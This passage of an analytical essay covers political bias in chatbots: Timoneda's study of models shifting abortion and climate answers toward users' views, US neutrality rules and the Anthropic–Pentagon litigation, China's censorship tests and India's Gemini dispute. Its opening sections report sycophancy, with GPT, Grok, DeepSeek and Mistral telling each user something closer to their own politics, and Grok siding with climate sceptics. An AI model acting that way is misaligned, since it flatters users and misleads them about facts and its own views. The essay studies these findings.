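| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | From 0.09 to 8.21 across the groups of users |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | From 6.65 to 8.35 across the groups of users |
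| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | None |

GPT answered nearly everyone and shifted its answers towards the views of whoever was asking. Timoneda calls this unequal, because strong liberals got the answer that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases while strong conservatives got a compromise. But GPT's average for a user who had revealed nothing was 6.79, so it moved about as far towards conservatives as towards liberals, from a relatively liberal starting position.

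Grok accommodated only conservatives, giving strong conservatives the strictest possible answer and strong liberals a roughly centrist one. Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strong conservatives and almost never with anyone else. Some of its answers to strong conservatives were liberal, so they did not reliably get agreement. This may or may not be favouritism, because a user might prefer a balanced summary to an argument. It is still unequal treatment, and Anthropic has promised to treat the two sides alike.

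Models that refused to answer the final question had not always stayed neutral. DeepSeek and Mistral agreed more and more with the user's remarks before that question was asked. A user could leave the conversation believing that DeepSeek was on their side, although it had declined to say so when asked.

All six systems readily agreed with users about pizza, so they were able to adapt to a user's views even though they held back on abortion. None gave way on Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral affirmed the scientific consensus on climate change to both believers and sceptics. Gemma affirmed it too, but took no position in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Grok scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the consensus when it had no information about the user, and 6.78 with strong sceptics. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it sided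 with them outright, calling the warming mostly natural and the threat exaggerated.

Timoneda had run the abortion script on an older version, Grok 3, in February 2026. When it took a position, it accommodated both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 no longer accommodated liberals. If refusals count as the midpoint, the average barely changed, from 5.10 to 4.72, so an ordinary bias score would not have shown the shift. The shift is consistent with Musk's stated aims, but Timoneda cannot tell whether xAI intended it.

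The study covers few topics, and most systems took positions on abortion so rarely that some averages rest on few answers. The result for GPT is the most reliable because it answered nearly everyone. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) also supports the general finding. It reports that a user's stated ideology influenced models' answers far more than any other personal detail. In the openly available models, ideology accounted for between 12 and 37 per cent of the variation, while nothing else reached 2 per cent.

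### When adapting to a user is respect

Some adaptation is plainly useful. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, give the example of a business email making a counteroffer. How directly the writer should disagree depends on whether the recipient is in Japan, Iran or Italy, and a model that ignored this would give bad advice. They want a model to make clear which parts of someone's identity it is relying on, ask when unsure, and invite correction.

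If the trade unionist at the picket line compared advice with someone who had no objection to crossing it, both would understand why the advice differed, because each had asked what to do. The strong liberal and the strong conservative asked GPT whether abortion should be legal, a question about a law that would bind them both. If they compared answers, the only explanation for the difference would be that GPT had told each of them something closer to what they already thought. This is sycophancy, and as Timoneda points out, neither user can see it because each sees only one conversation.

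A defender of GPT could say that good teachers also start from what a student believes. A chatbot might tell the conservative that if a fetus has the same right to life as a child, a strict law follows, and tell the liberal what follows from a different premise. This would be respectful if the chatbot stated the premise and gave the same account of it to anyone who asked. The user would then learn something about the argument and could still reject it.

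Chatbots have less room to tailor their answers to a user's politics on questions of fact. *AI Pandering* describes conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety in which chatbots expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts, depending on the politics they inferred. Timoneda found that most systems held much firmer, perhaps because the scripts asked for a verdict, and a model can keep its verdict while softening the rest of its answer. A vaccine is as safe for a conservative as for a liberal, so respect for either community can't justify telling them different things about it.

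Grok's answers on gun control come closest to deferring to a movement. After the abortion questions, the user raised a new subject, asking whether people should have free access to guns. Only Grok's answers varied with the user's views on abortion. In effect, it took the user's view on abortion as a sign of which side they were on and gave that side's position on guns. Philip Converse found that many voters do not hold their party's positions as a package. A Catholic who opposes both abortion and guns, for example, would have received an answer on guns that they disagreed with.

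### Leaders, members and motives

Leaders seem to want agreement somewhat more than members do. Musk moved Grok towards particular conclusions, and Bailey objected to a conclusion about Trump. Ordinary conservatives rate balanced answers highly and accept corrections from a left-leaning chatbot, though most chose a right-leaning one when they had only two options. A developer that gave a movement's leaders what they asked for could therefore make its chatbot more partisan than many members would like.

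This evidence cannot show why people complain. Musk may have believed that every change made Grok more accurate, and Rathje and colleagues' results suggest that this is an easy mistake to make. The experiments mostly recruited people from online survey panels, not activists, and conservatives who are content with ChatGPT do not write to xAI or sue Meta. The evidence also cannot show that only the right wants agreement. Liberals chose their own side's fact-checker more often than conservatives did, and there is no similar public record of a progressive owner rewriting a major chatbot's instructions.

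## Whether government power changes the claim

A movement that wins a national election can pressure every developer at once through government contracts and penalties, whereas Elon Musk could rewrite the instructions of only one company's chatbot. Government power makes it harder to justify deferring to the movement on cultural grounds, because people usually defend such deference as protection for groups that cannot protect themselves.

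### Protection for the weak

In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The Amish were few and had no wish to govern anyone else. Without the exemption, they would have had to give up part of their way of life or leave the state. In a footnote to a 1938 case about milk, the Court had hinted at a broader principle, that judges might look more closely at laws that burden "discrete and insular minorities", because ordinary politics may fail to protect them.

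American conservatives were in a very different position in 2025, when a president they had helped elect set political conditions on the chatbots that federal agencies buy. They may still be right about chatbots, but they cannot ask for deference on the ground that they are excluded from politics.

Political weakness is also an unstable basis for standing. If a movement had standing only while it was out of power, standing would have passed from conservatives to progressives in January 2025. After every election, a developer would have to reconsider which movements to defer to. The Amish claim is more stable because no likely election result would put the Amish in charge of Wisconsin's schools.

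Conservatives can reply that a movement may hold office and still be weak elsewhere. In 2018, Mitchell Langbert checked the voter registrations of professors at 51 leading American liberal arts colleges and found about ten Democrats for every Republican. Employees of the leading AI companies lean the same way. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that people are vulnerable to particular others, who owe them special care. On that view, a conservative student may have nothing to fear from the White House and still depend on the fairness of a professor or a chatbot.

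The reply refutes the idea that a Republican president cancels every Republican's complaint. Having Vance in office did not make it any easier for Erica Knight to get her post about him polished. But the reply supports a demand on the companies, which hold the power in question. When the movement makes its demand through the government instead, it is the stronger party, and the vendor is vulnerable because it could lose a contract.

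The American political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that success in one part of life should not give someone control of the others, so a rich man should not be able to buy votes. Conservatives could use this argument against liberal professors and engineers who use their professional positions for political ends, and their opponents could use it against a president who uses an election victory to control what chatbots say.

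### What a government may buy and whom it may punish

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects private speech from the government, but it does not stop the government from speaking for itself, a principle lawyers call the government speech doctrine. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that a city in Utah could keep a Ten Commandments monument in its park while refusing one from a small religious group, because permanent monuments in a public park are the city's own speech. In a 2017 trademark case, the Court warned that officials could misuse the doctrine by attaching a government label to private speech.

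When the government pays someone else to speak, it can decide what it is paying for. In 1991 the Court let it forbid doctors to advise patients about abortion as part of a federally funded family planning programme. But the government may not use the money to control what recipients say elsewhere. In 2013 the Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The rule was an unconstitutional condition because it governed what they believed and not only how they spent the grant.

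Companies that sell to the government also have some protection for their speech. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and publicly criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that a government may not end a contract in retaliation for speech on matters of public concern, though judges must weigh the contractor's rights against the government's interests as a customer.

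*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned government pressure on third parties. The National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easier on insurers' unrelated violations if they cut ties with the NRA. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Vullo could criticise the NRA and urge companies to leave it, but she could not use her regulatory power to coerce them into doing so.

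The Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice* a month later. Florida and Texas had limited large social media companies' power to remove or demote posts, after complaints that the companies silenced conservatives. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority explained that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state may not change the selection just to create a better balance of views.

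A law requiring every chatbot in the United States to be politically neutral would probably conflict with *Moody*, because a developer that decides how its model should discuss abortion is acting somewhat like an editor. The analogy is uncertain, though. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether a company that leaves such decisions to an AI tool has made an expressive choice, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Supporters of neutrality have a stronger legal case when the government is the buyer.

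### The order under these rules

An agency that answers veterans' letters with a chatbot is speaking through it, much as the Utah city spoke through its monument. The agency can therefore probably require accurate and nonpartisan replies, and even decide how they discuss race. MLex, a legal news service, made a similar point about the 2025 order, saying that the government's broad power over purchasing may let it influence AI companies' speech even when it could not ban that speech.

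The AI order's effect outside government contracts is harder to judge. On the day Trump signed it, the Center for Democracy & Technology noted in Axios that the government may not use its spending to control what contractors say elsewhere. FIRE, a free speech group, describes a court ruling that partly blocked Trump's separate order on DEI because it restricted speech "outside the scope of the federal funding". The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argues that the AI order would make technology companies conform to the administration's ideology. But the AI order is easier to defend legally than the DEI order, because it covers only the models that agencies buy.

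Large companies can keep those models separate from their public ones, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025. A smaller developer might find it cheaper to change its only model for everybody. Unless officials had demanded the change, that would be a commercial decision, which the First Amendment does not forbid. At the signing, Trump encouraged all American companies to join him in rejecting "poisonous Marxism in our technology", which *Vullo* leaves him free to do. His legal position would be much weaker if a contracting officer hinted that a company's public chatbot would affect its chances of a sale.

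Enforcement could also make a lawful rule unlawful. FIRE gives the example of a tax exemption offered only to Democrats, which would plainly be unconstitutional even though no state has to offer the exemption. Similarly, no agency has to buy a chatbot, but an agency that cancelled contracts over left-leaning answers and ignored right-leaning ones would risk being accused of viewpoint discrimination. Smolla (2026), a law professor at Vermont Law and Graduate School, calls the ban on such discrimination an "uber norm" of the First Amendment. The agency could answer that the chatbot's words were the agency's own speech, but that would not help if it had really cancelled the contract because the company's chief executive had criticised the president.

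### "Woke" as an accusation against Anthropic

That kind of motive was central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The dispute did not arise under the order and had little to do with slanted answers. Since 2024, defence agencies had used Claude under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then demanded the right to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February 2026.

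The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denounced its "Silicon Valley ideology", declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Critics had earlier called ChatGPT "woke" for refusing to write a poem about Trump. Trump was now applying the word to a company that objected to mass surveillance, as many people on the right also do. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026) and the libertarian Cato Institute filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic.

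Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. Under her reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic first had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures. Lin found direct evidence in the Pentagon's memorandum, which said the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused in private, and it failed. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a top secret clearance.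 Days before declaring Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had considered using a law that would have treated it as essential to national security.

Lin cited *Vullo* against the government's argument that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. She also held that the government had not acted as an ordinary customer, who can stop buying. Trump's directive covered agencies with no military role, and Hegseth's required contractors to drop Anthropic even for work unrelated to the military. According to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, her order allows the government to choose another supplier by lawful means.

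Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the parallel designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the Pentagon had harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the harm. Anthropic had argued for limits on military AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded by offering it more work, acting against it only when the negotiations failed. Katsas also thought that Hegseth's insults were a poor guide to whether his decision was lawful.

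Amodei refused the contract term and criticised it in the same statement, so the timing fits either explanation. Refusing is not necessarily speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) distinguishes punishing a company for declining to take part in something from punishing it for its opinions, but treats the "woke" remark as close to an admission of the second. The breadth of the measures Lin reviewed is better evidence of punishment for opinions, since a failed contract negotiation does not explain why the whole government should stop using Claude. The Washington court was reviewing a narrower measure, limited to the Pentagon's supply chain, which a contract dispute explains more easily. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) nevertheless considers the two courts' findings about motive inconsistent.

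Supporters of the Pentagon see a practical problem unrelated to anyone's opinions. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) said in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Lin had agreed that the Pentagon could choose a supplier without such conditions, so this is a good argument for ending the contract but a weaker one for the government's other actions.

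The Washington ruling could also matter for political slant. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that a developer "manipulates" a product under the statute when it trains a model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that the government could then treat any contractor with unwelcome restrictions as a risk. Officials who disliked a model's refusals on political subjects would still need a national security reason to act against its maker, but they might not need the neutrality order.

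The appeals ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

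### China's "core socialist values"

China regulates every chatbot offered to its public, not only those its government buys. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, providers of generative AI must uphold "core socialist values", a set of 12 that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012, including prosperity, harmony, patriotism, democracy and freedom. The measures forbid content that promotes ethnic hatred or violence, as many countries might, but also content that calls for overthrowing the socialist system.

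A technical document from February 2024 set out tests for the values. A developer compiles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and checks a sample of the model's answers, at least 90 per cent of which must be acceptable. The developer also compiles at least 500 questions the model should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. When sampled, the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set covers China's political system, customs, ethnic groups, history and heroes, so a developer cannot pass by building a model that never talks about China. Regulators use the results when deciding whether to let a service open to the public.

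This standard is far more precise than anything American officials have written about neutrality. It gives developers the numbers that the Business Software Alliance could not find in GSA's drafts. But precision does not make it fair, because the state decides which answers are acceptable.

Some of what Chinese regulators want is ordinary cultural knowledge. A chatbot in Chengdu should know how families sweep their ancestors' graves at the Qingming festival, and a foreign developer could respect that custom without taking a position on the Communist Party. But the party speaks for itself when it decides what a chatbot may say about the party's record. Mitra and colleagues point out that DeepSeek refuses questions about Tiananmen Square and Taiwanese independence. The 1989 protesters were Chinese too, so refusing to discuss them can hardly count as a Chinese custom.

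The party claims to represent the whole nation, and no opposition party can test that claim in an election. A developer that adopted the official list would be deferring to the ruling party. To defer to Chinese culture, it would do better to ask Chinese people about their norms, as Yao and colleagues did, although people may be cautious about what they tell a researcher.

### India and the question about Modi

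India's government does face elections, and one was weeks away when it objected to Gemini. In February 2024 a user asked the chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had called his policies fascist, and mentioned his party's Hindu nationalism and its treatment of dissent and religious minorities. It was much more guarded when asked the same about Trump.

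Modi's supporters had a fair complaint about that difference, which any paired test would have found. But Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, went further and wrote that the answer directly violated India's rules for online platforms and several provisions of its criminal law. Google said that it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics.

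On 1 March the ministry advised platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and Chandrasekhar explained that the advice was aimed at large platforms. Two weeks later the ministry withdrew the advice to get permission but still asked companies to label such models and to prevent bias and threats to elections. Meanwhile, Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about the Indian election. Both Modi's voters and opposition voters lost those answers, though only the government had threatened anyone.

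The permission rule has not returned. National guidelines published in November 2025 relied mainly on existing laws, and rules that took effect in February 2026 dealt with labelling AI-generated media and removing unlawful posts faster. Officials can still pressure companies informally. In March 2025 the ministry contacted X after Grok answered Indian users with Hindi slang and insults, though people of any party might have complained about those replies.

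India has strong cultural claims on AI developers. Its constitution lists 22 languages, and a model that handles Hindi well may fail a farmer who speaks Santali. The government's translation programme, Bhashini, is meant to help, and a future government of another party could continue it unchanged. Whether Modi is a fascist, by contrast, is a question about one politician, and a minister who defends him from a chatbot is not defending Indian culture. His party won about 37 per cent of the vote in the 2024 election, so most voters chose somebody else.

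### The same rule in opponents' hands

One way to test whether a whole country could accept a rule, or whether it serves one party, is to imagine that party's opponents enforcing it. Suppose a Democratic president kept the wording of Trump's neutrality principle except for replacing "ideological dogmas such as DEI" with "ideological dogmas such as Christian nationalism". The order's introduction would cite Grok's worst answers, and officials appointed by Democrats would decide which answers broke the rule. A conservative who would call that order censorship has a reason to object to the existing one.

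GSA's requirement of reasonable efforts at accuracy passes this test fairly easily, because neither party wants its tax office to give wrong answers. The measures against Anthropic do much worse. If a Democratic president called xAI a "far-right company" and told every defence contractor to stop dealing with it, few of Trump's supporters would accept that a failed contract negotiation fully explained the order. *Vullo* is a real example of the same reversal. The regulator served a Democratic governor and targeted the NRA, a conservative organisation. The American Civil Liberties Union represented the NRA in the Supreme Court, although it disagrees with the NRA about guns. Two years later Lin used the precedent to protect a company Trump had called "woke".

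Progressives should apply the test to their own rules. In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB told agencies to assess AI systems that significantly affect people's rights, reduce discrimination by those systems, and consult the affected communities. An agency that could not meet the minimum standards for a system had to stop using it. A second memo that September applied the same standards to AI that agencies buy. According to Brookings, Biden had warned in his executive order that irresponsible AI could deepen inequality, while Trump called the focus on equity "toxic" ideology.

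Biden's memos were mostly about what a system does to people, such as wrongly denying someone benefits, and less about what a chatbot says about politics. Testing for unequal errors would protect a white Republican as well as a black Democrat, so it should survive a change of government. "Equity" is more doubtful, because its supporters think of it as fairness while many conservatives understand it as favouring some groups to equalise results. Progressives who were comfortable with Biden's officials choosing which communities to consult might be less comfortable if Trump's officials chose evangelical churches and gun owners.

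The change of administration in 2025 provided a partial test. Trump's OMB replaced Biden's March 2024 memo that April, and *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the two. The new memo gave less priority to bias and equity, and dropped election systems and many educational uses from the list of AI presumed to need extra care. But it kept civil rights among the interests that agencies must protect, and it still required agencies to stop using systems that fall short. Friedler helped write the Biden memo and might be expected to find that it lasted, but anyone can check the wording. An administration hostile to the word "equity" kept much of the earlier policy, which suggests that the policy was more than a partisan tool.

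The neutrality memo may face a similar test. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* gives its expiry date as 11 December 2027. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so his budget director will decide whether to extend the memo. The order behind it has no expiry date, but a Democrat who won in 2028 could revoke it or replace the example it gives. Conservatives who would dislike the replacement have a reason to support the independent evaluators that Rozado proposed.
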